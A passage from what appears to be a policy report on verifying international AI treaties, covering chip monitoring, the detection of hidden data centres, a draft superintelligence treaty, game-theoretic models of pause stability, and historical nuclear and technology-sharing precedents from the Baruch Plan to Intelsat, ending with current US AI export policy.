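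Inspectors also need to know that the log is true. They could pick jobs from it and repeat parts of them on separate computers that both governments trust. Repeating a stretch of a training run, for example, should turn one saved version of the model into the next. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this, including that a cheater might design code and data to pass the spot checks, and that the same model doesn't always give exactly the same output. Scher and Thiergart say that getting computers both sides trust is "a tall order".

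Other instruments would monitor the chips from outside. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the log, and power meters would show whether the chips were doing more work than the log recorded. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power and network use. But the chips' owners were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises the work.

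A cruder method is to slow the cables between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. A site built from such groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model, and inspectors would not need to see the site's code.

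A treaty might also require safety tests. Some chips have a secure mode that runs only code both sides have approved, so inspectors could test a model without being able to copy it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined government. The tests are also still immature.

The best of these tools resemble the missile scanner at Votkinsk, which let inspectors answer one narrow question while revealing little else. But a data centre holds models worth stealing, and a register of every large site would also be a list of targets. The draft treaty counts the concentration of chips as an advantage because it makes them easier to disable if a country cheats, though a general might see it as a reason not to sign. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between checking and security.

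### How much of this exists

The table combines estimates by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Ansari. The "guarantee processor" is a second chip, sealed in a case with the AI chip, that monitors what the AI chip does.

| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and filming chips | possible at once | needs physical access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | long-established methods | success depends on people talking |
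| Power meters, cloud companies' records | exist today | work best with a cooperative owner |
| Slow cables between groups of chips | minor changes to existing equipment | new training methods may need less data exchange |
| Guarantee processor added to existing chips | under two years to design and test one version | a state might break into it |
| Metering built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years of research, then about 4 years to spread | requires trust in whoever makes the chips |
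| Re-running jobs, analysing network traffic | unsolved research problems | false code and data |

These estimates apply only if someone is doing the work. The two years that Scher and Thiergart estimated ended in November 2026. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on mechanisms inside chips, and in April 2026 Ansari still classed metering as lacking a working prototype.

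Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Building metering into new chips and waiting for them to spread would take five and a half to eight years. Ansari thinks chip production may only stay concentrated enough for about that long.

Governments would not have to wait for all this technology, because giving inspectors more access can make up for what is missing. Under the draft treaty, chips that nobody can check must stay switched off, with inspectors confirming that they are off. This is expensive but works with any chip. Ansari also argues that the devices need only show that someone has tampered with them, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, and don't have to resist every attack.

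### Looking for hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on a building of its size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

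Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100 chips if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, outsiders could not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more. Sales records also help. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

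How much a hidden site matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. A secret site with 10,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in just over a day. Two other proposals would set the limit at 10²⁷. The same site would need more than three years to exceed that, and one with 100,000 H100s would need about four months. A higher limit is easier to police, but it permits more powerful models.

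Several small sites can also train one model together over a network, and methods for this are improving. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on finding the sites.

Every secret project needs staff who could talk, and they may be the best source of information about it. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, but an engineer in a Chinese or Russian military laboratory would still take a grave risk by talking. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until some of its scientists defected.

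### Limits on research

Counting chips becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years 16 chips could do what had taken 432. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have been equal to about two years of this progress. A lasting limit on AI would therefore have to cover research as well as hardware.

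The evidence that anyone could check limits on building advanced AI is weak. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the inventions used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable".

Many ideas that work in small AI models fail in large ones, and researchers need more chips to find out which. A secret team could therefore develop ideas unnoticed but would become easier to detect when it tested them at scale. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier of AI, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work.

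Scher lists 28 possible measures, including auditors inside AI companies, sting operations and software that searches a company's code for forbidden research. Some would discourage research or slow its spread but not verify anything, and some are not ready for use. The code-searching software, for example, would itself be an AI that someone might fool. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. It also has little bearing on a government that breaks the rules itself, since that government would not prosecute its own scientists.

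If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project could be harder to detect because it would need fewer people who might talk. But inspectors could monitor those systems far more closely than they could ethically monitor human researchers.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The draft treaty of November 2025 shows how much a full agreement would demand. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to everyone's life. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. Its main rules are:

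- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that.
- For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve the work in writing.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters.
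- Governments must ban or monitor research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train.
- A country with credible evidence of a violation may, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the equipment involved.

The draft's inspection rules have a serious gap. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves a surprise inspection, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, the two countries with the most chips. Either could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, though a refusal would look suspicious and each country would keep its own spies and satellites.

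The right to strike is also hard to believe in. Members promise not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed would decide for itself whether the strike was justified.

The draft would let existing models keep running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious these models could do much to help build superintelligence. That judgement is now out of date, because AI does a growing share of the leading labs' research. A treaty signed today would also have to monitor what running models were doing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder than detecting training. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty and suggest building up to it in stages.

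Plan A, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, would let development continue for longer. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips, and all training would happen in audited data centres. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because more chips will have spread by then and someone may already have trained a dangerous model.

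### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds a problem for any long pause, even if both countries obey it. In the paper's main example, one country is six months behind the other when both stop. If the follower then cheats and the leader stays still, the follower catches up in 12 months rather than six. This is because about 81 percent of its progress had come from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it draws closer. In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time is

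*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

where *G* is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *a* is the speed of its own research.

*G* stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has a higher *a* and catches up faster. This gives the leader less time to notice and respond, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

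Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the model, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from breaking out without a response from its rival. If the rival detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent, but reaching that level costs more when there is less time to detect a breakout. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, the difference between the values of restraint and a race.

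| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Would both pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | no |

Cooperation ends at month 18.9, when the cost reaches 1.5 and the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheating country to catch up before it ends. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries never agree to pause. Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader is slow to restart its programme. It lasts 14.8 months if restarting takes one month and 10.9 if it takes two.

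Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The six-month lag comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed that the follower always has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. The model leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspectors might learn. Gan also assumed that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start gets ahead for a while, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first.

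Greater fear of catastrophe doesn't always help either. In one version, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher risk estimates, which give a race an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather let a rival cheat than join such a race, so its threat to respond isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and cooperation becomes possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

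The six-month lag matches a 2025 estimate by Scher and colleagues that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Gan took the six-month figure from the AI Futures Project, which proposes a range of four to eight months. The estimate for China is now more than a year old, and the gap could be quite different when a pause begins.

A shorter lag would make Gan's pause much harder to start. If China were only three months behind and still got about four-fifths of its progress from learning from the leader, the simplified formula would give a catch-up time of about six months. At the original monitoring cost, the two countries need at least 6.89 months, so they would not agree to pause even on the first day. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At half the monitoring cost, a pause could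 begin in either case.

The draft treaty partly addresses this by letting its Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If compute stopped growing, catch-up times would no longer shrink for the reason Gan describes, but secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten them.

### Which agreement gives a cheat the smallest lead?

A chip that blocked forbidden training might seem to offer the strongest guarantee. *Part III* of a series on guarantee processors (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement. In one, the processors only report what the chips have done. In the other, every chip enforces a common set of rules that no country can change alone.

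Aarne and Petrie think the reporting agreement would probably be more stable than enforced rules, because a country that notices its rival cheating can immediately use its own chips without restriction. With enforced rules, a country that secretly finds a flaw can free its own chips while its rival's stay locked. The lock could then stop the victim of a breach from responding, although a limit that a state can't easily undo is usually a good reason to believe its promise.

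Their test is whether the first country to cheat gains too good a chance of winning the race. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, it holds when

*W*(1 − *r*)*q* < 1

where *W* is the value of winning, *r* is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the first cheat's chance of winning. With *W* at 1.5 and *r* at 10 percent, the agreement holds if *q* is below 74 percent. Fast detection should keep *q* close to one half. But if winning is worth 2, the limit drops to about 56 percent, and a small head start could be enough to break the agreement. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe. Most governments would prefer defeat, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting than these figures suggest.

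If a few hours of forbidden work could win the race or cause a disaster, a report would come too late, and enforced rules would be safer than reporting. Aarne and Petrie did not find that scenario particularly plausible in 2025. But they note that a reporting agreement could collapse suddenly, leaving both sides with huge numbers of unrestricted chips and a reason to use them immediately.

Either agreement depends on hardware that both sides trust. One suggestion is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If someone had altered 1,000 devices and inspectors examined one in every thousand devices overall, they would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of examining at least one altered device.

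### Civilian models in military hands

These checks would not cover most of the military AI in use today. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for work that uses thousands of chips for months, but a drone can find targets with a small processor and a model that needed far less training. The draft treaty on superintelligence would leave existing models in use and allow research on narrow applications such as robots for specific tasks, so an army could obey it and still build better autonomous weapons.

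Limits on civilian products would not solve this either. A guarantee processor can identify a calculation, but often not how someone will use the result. Aarne and Petrie ask how to ensure that a large fleet of civilian drones would not quickly become a military one, but have no ready answer. They suggest that a drone's AI might be trained to refuse offensive missions, but call this one of their most speculative ideas. Even a well-trained model would have to classify missions such as bombing an enemy airfield as offensive or defensive. No treaty could recall the open-weight models that Russian developers have already adapted for drones.

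Compute checks could do more about very large models that an army trains for itself, since inspectors could in principle examine the code and data. But those models would probably be in military data centres, which rivals have most reason to fear and where the draft treaty gives foreign inspectors less access than elsewhere. Scher and colleagues included this exception because armies and intelligence agencies might otherwise refuse all monitoring.

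## Have great powers shared a strategic technology before?

A leading state might try to reassure others by sharing a powerful technology instead of limiting it. There is no clear case of a great power giving a rival a decisive weapon that the rival lacked. Great powers have sometimes helped allies with such weapons. They have also spread civilian nuclear technology widely, and India used it to build a bomb.

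### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of State Department consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, worked out how the country might give up that monopoly. According to a US Congress study from the early 1970s, they started from the problem that inspectors cannot easily tell whether a nuclear plant is meant for electricity or bombs. They therefore proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. A country caught running its own uranium mine would have broken the rules whatever it meant to do with the ore, and other countries would find out long before it had a bomb.

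The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that nobody would have a large advantage if the system collapsed. But a country could seize the plants on its soil. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States, warned in his speech to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that a country with a seized plant might need only 12 months to build a bomb, rather than the several years it might need starting from nothing (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

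Baruch had made the consultants' plan tougher. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He also left more of the mining to private companies. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only after the control system was working, and he gave no date for this.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to act much sooner than the United States. The plan began with a survey of uranium, including Soviet deposits. Zaidi and Dafoe (*International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021) call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could collect the information and then abandon the process with little loss. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific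 progress, and that Washington wanted information on both before committing itself.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and settle the details of control separately. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. The Soviet Union itself recognised that nobody could guarantee that a second agreement on controls would follow.

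Both governments had reasons to refuse to go first. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to balance the large Soviet army. Truman wrote to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. Soviet diplomats asked what assurance they had that the Americans would ever destroy their bombs, and were told only that it would happen once safeguards protected everyone. They also rejected permanent inspectors on Soviet territory and would accept only periodic visits.

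Baruch's proposal had wide support elsewhere. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported home that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had spoken in favour. At the end of December the commission approved it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

A fairer order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. Many American officials thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and industry to catch up for many years, so they saw little need to trade away their lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August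 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda, and that Moscow was interested in propaganda too.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, finds that people who study AI mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, though some want to revive the idea of an international authority. Neither side wanted the plan to succeed, so its failure tells us little about whether a sharing plan could work between two governments that wanted it to.

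### Britain loses its share and gets it back

The United States was ending its atomic cooperation with Britain while it was offering to share atomic energy with the world. British scientists had started work on a bomb before the Americans, then joined the American project as junior partners. In September 1944, at Hyde Park in New York, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to a secret note, which the US State Department has since published. They promised "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat, unless both governments agreed to stop. They also rejected a proposal, urged by the physicist Niels Bohr, to tell the world about the project with a view to international control.

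Roosevelt died the next April, and in August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. The act barred the government from giving nuclear material to any foreign country (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). It also banned exchanges of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Congress never made that declaration because the Baruch Plan failed. Anyone who passed on secret data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

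Roosevelt had bound himself to the promise, but he was dead by the time Congress broke it, and few members knew what he had promised. Senator Brien McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such act if he had seen the wartime agreements.

Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. A 1951 amendment to the McMahon Act had let the United States share some restricted data, and Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, considered the act a mistake, according to the historian John Baylis. But Congress did not substantially change the law on weapons until after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Eisenhower then declared the two countries "interdependent", and in December he pressed congressional leaders for more freedom to cooperate with allies (Lowry 2018). In 1958 Congress allowed him to share weapon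 designs, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, which in practice meant Britain.

The resulting agreement took effect on 4 August 1958. American law still did not allow the transfer of complete weapons, the prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*, 1958). The next year, the two governments agreed that Britain could buy weapon parts other than the warheads themselves, and that each country could transfer nuclear materials to the other. They have extended the agreement ever since, and IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024) includes changes up to July 2024.

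The United States stopped sharing nuclear weapons technology with Britain when Britain had no bomb and resumed after Britain had built one. By then the United States was giving away much less, since Britain was already a nuclear power and would remain one. Both countries also feared the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union, too, withheld the bomb from an ally. It promised China a sample in 1957 but withdrew the offer in 1959 as relations worsened, and China tested a bomb of its own in 1964.

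### Atoms for Peace and the Indian bomb

In December 1953 Eisenhower made a more modest offer to the whole world, including the Soviet Union. In his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations, he proposed that the nuclear powers each give some uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The scheme was appealing partly because it could start small, before rivals had agreed on a full system of inspection.

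The Soviet Union was wary at first but joined the International Atomic Energy Agency when it opened in 1957. The agency never became the fuel bank Eisenhower had described, because governments preferred to deal directly with each other.

In one such deal, Canada agreed in April 1956 to supply India with a research reactor as foreign aid. According to NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay for the design and equipment and train the staff, India would provide the site and labour, and the reactor would be used only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water on a similar promise of peaceful use.

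The suppliers had plenty of warning. In 1968 Canadian inspectors told American diplomats that India had run some fuel through the reactor in a way that produces weapons-grade plutonium, and that it could make up to 12 kilograms a year, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. In 1970 Washington reminded India in writing that it would not regard a nuclear explosive as a peaceful use, whatever its purpose. By 1972 Canada's regulator thought that someone could divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap, according to an American embassy cable (US State Department's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974)).

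On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device that used plutonium from the Canadian reactor. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", so in its own view it had kept its word. In a report covered by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment says that India cheated and has since admitted testing a weapon design. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once and ended it in May 1976, but it could not recover the plutonium or undo the training.

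The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) blames lax safeguards. Better inspection would have helped, but the inspectors had noticed the suspicious fuel six years before India's test. The parties had never agreed on what "peaceful" meant in India's promise, and neither supplier had an attractive way to enforce it. The 1946 consultants wanted an international authority to run dangerous plants so that nobody would need to judge a government's intentions.

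### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the largest agreement to share a strategic technology. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to get them and accept inspections of their civilian plants. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members able to help must take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. In practice, this duty mainly concerns the five members the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

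Governments have largely kept the promise on technology. Around 30 countries have nuclear power stations, many of them with imported designs and fuel, and the international agency helps poorer members use radiation in hospitals and farming. But the countries that sell nuclear equipment have held back the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and after India's test they formed a group to coordinate their export rules. Some treaty members complain that these limits break Article IV. In 2008 the same group exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade, which gave India much of the treaty's benefit even though it has never joined.

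The record on disarmament is worse. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. Most of the reduction came from American and Russian cuts as the Cold War ended, and probably owed more to better relations than to Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states has disarmed, all are modernising their forces, and China is enlarging its arsenal. Since February 2026 no treaty has limited American or Russian warheads.

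The wording of Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a breach hard to prove. It commits members to pursue negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline, so a nuclear power can always say that it is willing to talk. The other members also gave up their best means of pressure in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

The NPT's steps came in much the same order as those the Soviet Union rejected in 1946. Weaker states first gave up the option of building a bomb and let inspectors in, while the stronger ones promised to disarm at some unspecified time. Most countries accepted this because they had much less reason than Stalin to want a bomb, and many had a nuclear ally to protect them. They also gained a good deal from their neighbours' promises not to build one, so the treaty was worth joining even if the great powers never disarmed. Four countries outside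 the recognised five now have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

The closest precedent for promising to share a decisive future technology with a rival comes from the 1980s. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find a way to shoot down nuclear missiles. Moscow feared that a working shield would allow an American first strike. Reagan offered to share the technology with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their first summit in Geneva in 1985, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

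Reagan described possible terms at the United Nations in September 1986. If either country decided after 1991 to deploy a missile shield, it would first have to offer a plan for sharing the benefits and for eliminating ballistic missiles. The two governments would then negotiate for up to two years. If they still disagreed, either could deploy its shield without the other's consent after giving six months' notice.

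Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev said he could not take the idea of sharing SDI seriously. He said the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil equipment, machine tools or milking machines, so sharing SDI would be a "second American revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought the United States would not share it.

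Gorbachev had the stronger argument in this exchange, because Western governments had coordinated an embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc since 1950. *Reagan and Russia* notes that a 1974 American directive banned the sale of the most powerful computers to communist countries. The United States was asking the Soviet Union to believe it would one day hand over a missile shield, which would need much better computers than the ones it was withholding.

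Reagan may well have been sincere in his offer to share missile defenses, but Gorbachev would have had to accept limits on Soviet missiles in return for a promise that only a future president could keep. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, years before there was anything to share. His successors would have had strong reasons to refuse, because an enemy that knows exactly how a missile defense works can more easily defeat it. Soviet engineers also could not easily have checked that the Americans had given them the best version.

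The leaders came close to a deal on the missiles themselves. In a transcript from the National Security Archive, the American secretary of state, George Shultz, proposes eliminating all strategic offensive weapons and all offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996. The talks broke down because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. So Gorbachev preferred a limit on the research, which he could partly observe, to waiting for a share of the technology.

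SDI never produced the shield Reagan had imagined, so nobody tested his promise to share it. The historian Raymond Garthoff, in *Reykjavik Summit*, still considers the meeting a breakthrough in arms control. The INF Treaty followed a year later, without any agreement on sharing.

### Intelsat

The United States gave up control of one valuable technology more or less as planned. In 1964 it and other mostly Western countries founded Intelsat to build and own a worldwide system of communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, managed Intelsat and at first held about 61 percent of the investment and the votes. Other members accepted this because no one else could offer such a system and because the founding agreement was temporary.

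They negotiated permanent terms between 1969 and 1971. The hardest question was how to move management from the American company to the organisation. The new terms took effect in 1973, and the transfer was complete by 1980, according to *Intelsat 12*.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model for an international AI project than the wartime atomic bomb programme, because people will probably use advanced AI mainly for business. The paper calls Intelsat proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, so the United States was not sharing the technology with its main rival. Intelsat's members were also sharing telephone and television links. The United States kept its military satellites to itself, and losing its majority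 in Intelsat did not put its security at risk.

### Promises made before the technology exists

The two clearest promises to share a strategic technology, both made before anyone knew who would win the race to build it, did badly. A state might seem most willing to make such a promise at that stage, since each side would be insuring itself against losing. But in both cases, people other than those who made the promise would have had to keep it. Roosevelt promised Britain collaboration ten months before the first atomic test, and Congress ended it within about two years. When Reagan offered to share missile defense with the Soviet Union, Gorbachev did not believe him.

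One problem with waiting to negotiate until a technology exists is that its owner then knows what it would be giving up. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but would not set a date for giving up its own bombs. The 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement worked better because Britain already had the bomb, so sharing no longer determined whether Britain would have one.

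Being an ally did not stop the United States from cutting off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, or the Soviet Union from doing the same to China in 1959. But allies had more ways to restore cooperation. British and American officials kept working together after the McMahon Act and could argue for its repeal, and a shared enemy eventually gave Congress a reason to listen. A rival that is cut off has no sympathetic officials in the other government to argue for restoring its access.

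It also matters whether a state shares the technology itself or only a service that uses it. Canada could not take back the reactor it had supplied to India or what Indian scientists had learned from it, whereas Intelsat's members received a service from satellites that the organisation kept. A service is safer to provide because the provider can easily cut it off, but recipients can rely on it less for the same reason.

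These are only six cases. Five involve nuclear weapons or defences against them, and the United States made or led the main offer in almost all of them. The cases also influenced one another. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan kept the McMahon Act's ban in place, and India's test changed how suppliers applied the NPT. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the years around the Baruch Plan are themselves a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

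Zaidi and Dafoe also mention a difference that would make sharing AI harder. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, so Britain's few hundred warheads could deter a Soviet Union that had tens of thousands. They see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop adding to a country's power. If they are right, a model that the leading country shared this year might be worth little to a rival next year, and the leading country would have to keep its promise again with every new model.

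## What do the leading states offer to share now, and why would they share or refuse?

Most of what the United States and China now offer other countries is for sale, or is software that anyone can download. Neither has publicly offered the other its best AI models or a say in how it develops them. Both have plenty to offer. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that a UN scientific panel found the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Russia has much less to share because its drone developers depend on foreign chips and models.

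### American sales, aid and military cooperation

The main American scheme is the American AI Exports Program, which Donald Trump ordered in 2025. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms. Companies form groups that sell a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, including military ones. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally be American. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", which under American law includes China and Russia.

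If the Commerce Department approves an AI export package, officials may promote it to foreign governments, review its export licence applications sooner and help it find finance, but they do not promise a licence or a loan. One stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, so the programme is partly a way to compete with China for customers.

Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI exports programme (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). The Commerce Department had chosen 33 groups by mid-November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy rather than approve deals that companies would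 pursue anyway. The government is unlikely to get any new promise from a recipient by approving a deal that would have happened without it.

Governments also negotiate directly. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Of these, 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies run, and up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The deal sets rules on who may enter the sites, use the chips remotely or become a customer, and American officials will keep checking that Qatar follows them.

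American aid for AI has been tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips that Qatar is buying. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reports that the US export credit bank authorised less than $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. In 2024 the Biden administration started a partnership that pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries.

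Washington shares military AI only with allies and partners. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System. The United States, Britain and Australia have gone further under their defence pact, AUKUS, exchanging AI models between their drones in a 2023 trial in England and retraining the models in flight to recognise new targets. Such sharing makes allies stronger and easier to fight alongside, but it does not reassure China.

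### Selling chips to China while limiting its access

Chips are the most important AI technology that the United States still supplies to China, its main rival. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it relaxed the policy in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials used to presume they would refuse a licence for a chip such as Nvidia's H200, but now decide case by case. The seller must certify that there is enough supply for American buyers, have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory, and guard against unknown customers and remote users.

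Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in third countries, until the American government restricted this too. Since 19 November, data centres have needed a licence to use these chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or any other country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American buyers.

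*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits, and says the government still wants the world to adopt American technology. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a more specific aim from the rule, which is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

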